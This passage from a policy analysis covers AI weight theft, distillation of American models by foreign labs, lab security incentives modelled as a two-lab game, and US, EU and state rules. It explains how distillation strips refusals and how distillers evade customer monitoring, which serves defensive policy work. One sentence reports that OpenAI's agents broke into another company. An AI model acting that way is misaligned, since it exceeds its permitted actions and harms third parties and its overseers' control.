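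Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged these limits in his April memo. He wrote that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but let foreign companies sell similar models at lower prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that the copies "appear to match" American models. A copy that does well on public tests may still be weaker at tasks the tests don't cover.

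Kratsios also warned that distillation can remove an American model's safeguards. A developer that wants only the original model's abilities can leave refusals out of the training data. As with stolen weights, the original lab cannot monitor the distilled model's users or cut them off.

Distillation can save a lot of money. Even at ten times RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of running a model, 10 billion tokens would cost no more than $500,000. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million in computing, a figure the agencies called misleading because it left out the value of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. Distillation therefore seems to have saved DeepSeek money without removing its need for a large computing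 budget.

Distillation also complicates the doubters' argument that stolen weights are worth little because open-weight models are only months behind. Z.AI and Moonshot AI make some of the strongest of those models. If they kept up partly by distilling American ones, the gap might widen once labs stopped selling their best models or got better at blocking distillation. A rival would then have more to gain from stealing the weights.

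### Why a security level does not cover the answers

A lab could in principle meet every requirement of SL5 and still have its model's abilities copied through distillation. RAND's levels measure how hard it is to steal a model's weights, but distillation uses the model's answers, which the lab deliberately sells to customers.

RAND considers a related attack called model extraction, in which someone uses a model's answers to work out its weights or design. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of some OpenAI models this way. A lab can make extraction harder by giving customers less technical information with each answer, and ISL2 includes such a measure. But distillation needs only the answers themselves, which the lab has to give its customers.

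A cap on outgoing data doesn't help much either. At about 4.5 bytes per token, a lab could send out a billion tokens of answers in less than four weeks, even under the strictest cap calculated earlier, about 2 kilobytes a second.

A lab that sells a model therefore has to watch its customers for signs of distillation. According to Help Net Security, these include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies want labs to verify customers' identities more carefully and share information with one another, because a campaign spread across several companies may look harmless to each one.

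They also suggest that labs limit the reasoning shown to suspected distillers, vary the answers, or quietly switch them to a weaker model. These measures make the collected data less useful, but a lab that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller will be selling that customer a worse product without saying so. Distillers can also compare answers from several accounts to learn which accounts the lab has flagged. Uren doubted that the American government's plans would worry China's AI labs much.

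## Who would bear the cost of stronger security

Isolating networks, vetting staff and monitoring customers all cost a lab money or slow its research. If these measures prevent a theft, much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors that would otherwise face a new rival and anyone a thief might attack with the model. A lab that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to buy less security than the public would want.

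AI Lab Watch, the blog that reviewed the labs' policies in 2025, argued that no lab was planning for SL5 because a lab that adopted it alone would become less competitive, except perhaps as a preferred supplier to the American government. Dean thought that American labs had little reason even to reach SL3 in 2025, because DeepSeek's open models were close behind and a lab gained more by letting many employees work with its weights than by restricting access.

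### When two labs would each hold back

An example with invented numbers shows how two labs can each choose weak security even though both would prefer to be secure. Suppose the labs have equally good models, and a state will steal from whichever has weaker security.

- Strict security costs the lab that adopts it 3 points, mainly in slower research.
- A theft costs each lab 4 points, because both then face a new competitor. The state succeeds unless both labs are secure.
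- If only one lab adopts strict security, customers worth 2 points move from it to the faster lab.

| | Lab B adopts strict security | Lab B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adopts strict security | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 9, B loses 2 |
| Lab A holds back | A loses 2, B loses 9 | A loses 4, B loses 4 |

If B adopts strict security, A loses 3 points by doing the same and 2 by holding back. If B holds back, A loses 9 points by adopting strict security and 4 by holding back. A does better by holding back in both cases, and so does B. Each therefore loses 4 points, when they would have lost 3 if both had adopted strict security.

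Suppose no customers would switch labs. A lab that adopts strict security alone loses 7 points, and a lab that holds back always loses 4. If both adopt it, each loses 3. A lab would then want strict security if it were more than 75 per cent sure that its rival had it too. Proof of the rival's security would therefore be enough to make a lab want the same, because neither lab would gain by cheating.

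If customers do move, the labs would need a penalty for cheating as well as proof of each other's security, since a lab gains 1 point by holding back on security when it knows its rival is secure. With a fine of 2 points, cheating would leave a lab worse off on average only if an inspector caught it more than half the time.

A lab that is far ahead has more reason to act alone. The state would gain little by stealing from the weaker lab, so the leader could prevent most of the damage on its own. This would cost it 5 points, 3 for the security and 2 in lost customers, and would be worth doing if the lab would lose more than that in a theft. A model that can automate AI research might well be valuable enough to justify this. But the lab would still ignore harm to other people. If a theft did 20 points of damage and only 4 fell on the lab, it would not pay for the security, even though the security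 was worth far more than it cost.

Labs would also find it hard to prove how secure they are. AI Lab Watch argued that a company can't demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so each lab will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. This is too pessimistic about the lower levels, which hired attackers could test, but closer to the truth for SL5. At that level, an inspector could confirm only that a lab had built the recommended defences, not that they would hold. Rivals might still accept the inspection as proof of effort.

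Labs do sometimes make large sacrifices without waiting for their competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it would hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. But it adopted those requirements after its agents had publicly broken into another company and Congress had started asking questions. A theft that nobody discovers would put much less pressure on a lab. OpenAI's delays are therefore good evidence that a lab will make sacrifices to prevent another public failure, but weaker evidence that it will do as much to prevent a theft that would go undetected.

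### Promises that depended on rivals

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less, but they attached different conditions.

OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

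Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI had included the last condition to avoid such a race. The condition requires OpenAI to stay above a careless competitor's level, but OpenAI could still end up only slightly above it. The condition would also be hard to apply to weight security, because OpenAI would need to know how well the competitor guarded its weights.

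Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

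The labs defend themselves by arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if the others leak. Google DeepMind calls the safety and security of frontier AI "a global public good" and says some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the company's policy, reports that the company considers faster work towards common standards vital. The labs' argument is good when several of them have equally dangerous models, because criminals who fail at one can try the next. It is much weaker for a lab with a clear lead, because a state that has stolen the second-best model still has a reason to want the best.

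The critics largely accept that a lab can't afford SL5 alone. AI Lab Watch asked labs to admit when competition had pushed their security below the level they thought appropriate, and to call loudly for an arrangement for all frontier developers to improve together. OpenAI and Anthropic committed to part of this in their clauses, where both promised to say so if they lowered their safeguards. But a lab whose plans were too weak from the start would have nothing to announce, because it would never have to lower them.

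The labs have no good reason to refuse to state publicly what security level they think is necessary. Doing so would not slow research, and they could name the level without describing any weakness an attacker could use. The statement might embarrass a lab or worry its investors, but that is a much smaller burden than adopting SL5.

The labs took different approaches in 2026. Anthropic's new policy, with its separate recommendations for the whole industry, comes close to what the critics had asked for. But it no longer requires protection from state-level theft before the company goes ahead, so Anthropic can continue without that protection whether or not its competitors are careless.

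Google DeepMind's April 2026 overview repeats the argument about industry-wide adoption but omits the 2025 sentence about the company's own adoption. The framework allows the company to judge a model's security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. This may only require Google DeepMind to match a careless competitor, whereas OpenAI had promised to remain more secure than one. If every lab used this rule and one cut its security, the others could do the same and all could still judge their security adequate.

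As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework that Axios reported on in August, so its 2025 clause probably still applies.

### What governments can supply

A lab can't provide some kinds of security itself, however much it spends. The SL5 Task Force's draft acknowledged that a company can't search intelligence files when it vets an engineer. A company also sees only the attacks it detects on its own systems. An intelligence agency that has penetrated a foreign spy service might learn which lab that service is targeting, which employee it hopes to recruit or which supplier it has already compromised. A government can also prosecute spies, lend specialists who have defended secret networks, and provide guarded sites that already meet its standards for intelligence work.

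Government help also makes security cheaper for the lab. If taxpayers covered 2 of the 3 points in the example, a lab with a secure rival would lose 1 point by adopting strict security and 2 by holding back, so neither lab would gain by cheating. A lab that expected its rival to hold back would still hold back too, because it would lose 7 points by adopting alone and only 4 by holding back. Public money would therefore work best if the labs could also check on each other.

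The American government had started to offer such help before the critics made their case in 2025. The Biden administration told agencies in a framework to make sure that AI companies could get relevant counter-intelligence information, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a heading on high-security data centres, according to Chiang's list of its contents. These were for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and a lab could not necessarily train its own models there.

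The main offer came in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

- sharing information about threats
- helping to vet staff
- joint exercises in which specialists play the attacker
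- research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This closely matches what the SL5 Task Force said labs would need. But the memorandum says that partnerships "may" include these things, so agencies don't have to offer any particular one, and companies don't have to accept. It sets no security level that a partnership must reach. The baseline security practices it orders apply to the government's own national security systems, not to the labs.

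The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum also requires vendors to get government approval before disabling or altering AI systems that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agencies can grant exceptions. The memorandum does not require labs to accept military work in order to get security help, but a lab that wants to limit how the armed forces use its models might hesitate to rely on the same agencies for security.

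Stronger security would also burden employees. Government vetting would let officials examine their finances and relationships, and those who failed might lose access to the work they were hired to do. Foreign citizens would be the worst affected under the existing clearance system.

### What the American government has asked of the labs

The White House memo on distillation, which Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026, imposes almost no obligations on the labs. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration committed to share information about foreign distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate against them, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* describes the document as a policy memo. It sets no standard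 for protecting model weights, which are not taken in distillation.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for further measures, including specific ways to hold distillers accountable and a link to their access to advanced chips. A bill in the House of Representatives would go further than the memo by requiring the government to publish a list of companies that extract capabilities from American models and authorising sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the day before Kratsios signed the memo, but it still had to pass both chambers. Like the memo, the bill would punish the copiers without specifying how labs should protect their weights.

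The memo included a promise to help labs coordinate but did not remove a legal obstacle. According to Just Security, companies shared little information about distillation because their lawyers were unsure what competition law allowed them to share. The article predicted that courts would permit narrow sharing of security information, but only after examining each case, and called for a general assurance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies gave one for ordinary cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote it into law a year later.

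Competition law could be a bigger problem for an agreement on SL5 than for sharing the names of fraudulent accounts. Sharing names doesn't restrict anyone's research, but if the leading labs all agreed to measures that slowed their work, that might look like an agreement not to compete. The labs would probably want explicit government approval before signing. This partly excuses them for not agreeing on a common security level themselves, but they could still have asked the government to set one.

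In June, President Trump also signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under a voluntary arrangement, developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This access is subject to protections against hackers, insiders and the misuse of intellectual property. The order says that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

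Officials have not published the arrangement's detailed rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the rules reportedly require submitted models to stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with limited access for the company's employees and detailed records of who uses the models. If the report is right, this is the nearest thing to a federal rule on weight security, but it covers a very short part of a model's life. A thief could take the weights during the months of development before the review, or after it, when the model is on the company's ordinary servers.

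The labs made broader promises on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave
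2. an internal team to check that the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord does not appear to require any particular protection for model weights. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concern cyber, biological and chemical dangers and commit companies to ensuring that their models do not break into other systems, but none mentions thieves breaking into the labs. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two labs could pass their audits after very different checks.

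Parts of the accord could still help. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and at those meetings they could agree on a security level for model weights. Their auditors could then check whether each lab meets it, which would give labs better evidence about their rivals than they have now. The accord also says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. But without a penalty, a lab caught cheating would lose only its reputation.

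### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have gone further than the federal government by making some security duties binding, but none of them requires a lab to reach SL4 or SL5. They mostly let each company decide which attackers it should be able to stop.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to define the attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders, non-state attackers from outside, and any others the company expects given what its models can do. A lab that expects a state to try to steal its weights should therefore plan for that. But the code does not specify when a lab must expect this or how large an operation it must withstand, so a company could list states as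 attackers and prepare only for their broad, untargeted attacks.

Regulators could press companies on that choice. The European Commission's requests about security practices in August 2026 might produce more detail than the labs' public summaries. But asking a company about its security doesn't require it to reach a particular level, and a regulator would need its own view of the threat before it could reject the company's answer.

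California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. In principle this covers every kind of attacker, including states, but the law sets no minimum standard for the defences. A company can therefore comply with modest security if it describes that security honestly, and promising more increases its legal risk.

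Unlike voluntary promises, the law carries a penalty. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The fine works like the penalty in the two-lab example, but it is small. At about half a per cent of the training cost that RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, it would hardly deter a lab that stood to gain months of faster research. Companies can also remove details from their published frameworks to protect their security, which makes false claims harder for a rival to spot.

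New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 called for reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", a phrase that could cover states. Lawmakers then revised it to follow California's approach more closely. Neither version tied the duty to a RAND security level or required protection against a top-priority state operation.

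The laws overlap enough for a company to address several of them in one document, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements", and a lab that did only this much would fall far short of what the critics want.

A stricter law could require SL5 of every lab in the United States. No lab would then lose customers to a less secure American rival, which was the main reason for holding back in the two-lab example. But their research would slow, and they would lose part of their lead over foreign companies. Suppose SL5 slows a lab's research by a quarter for a year, its foreign rival keeps its usual pace, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The lab would be certain to lose three months of its lead, but it would avoid the risk of losing all of it.

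If a lab starts 12 months ahead, SL5 is worth the delay when the chance of theft that year is above 25 per cent. If it starts only four months ahead, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. A government that believes the American lead is short therefore has less reason to impose SL5 to protect it, although it might still do so to prevent misuse of a dangerous model. The calculation also depends heavily on how much SL5 would slow research, which no frontier lab has yet measured at full scale.
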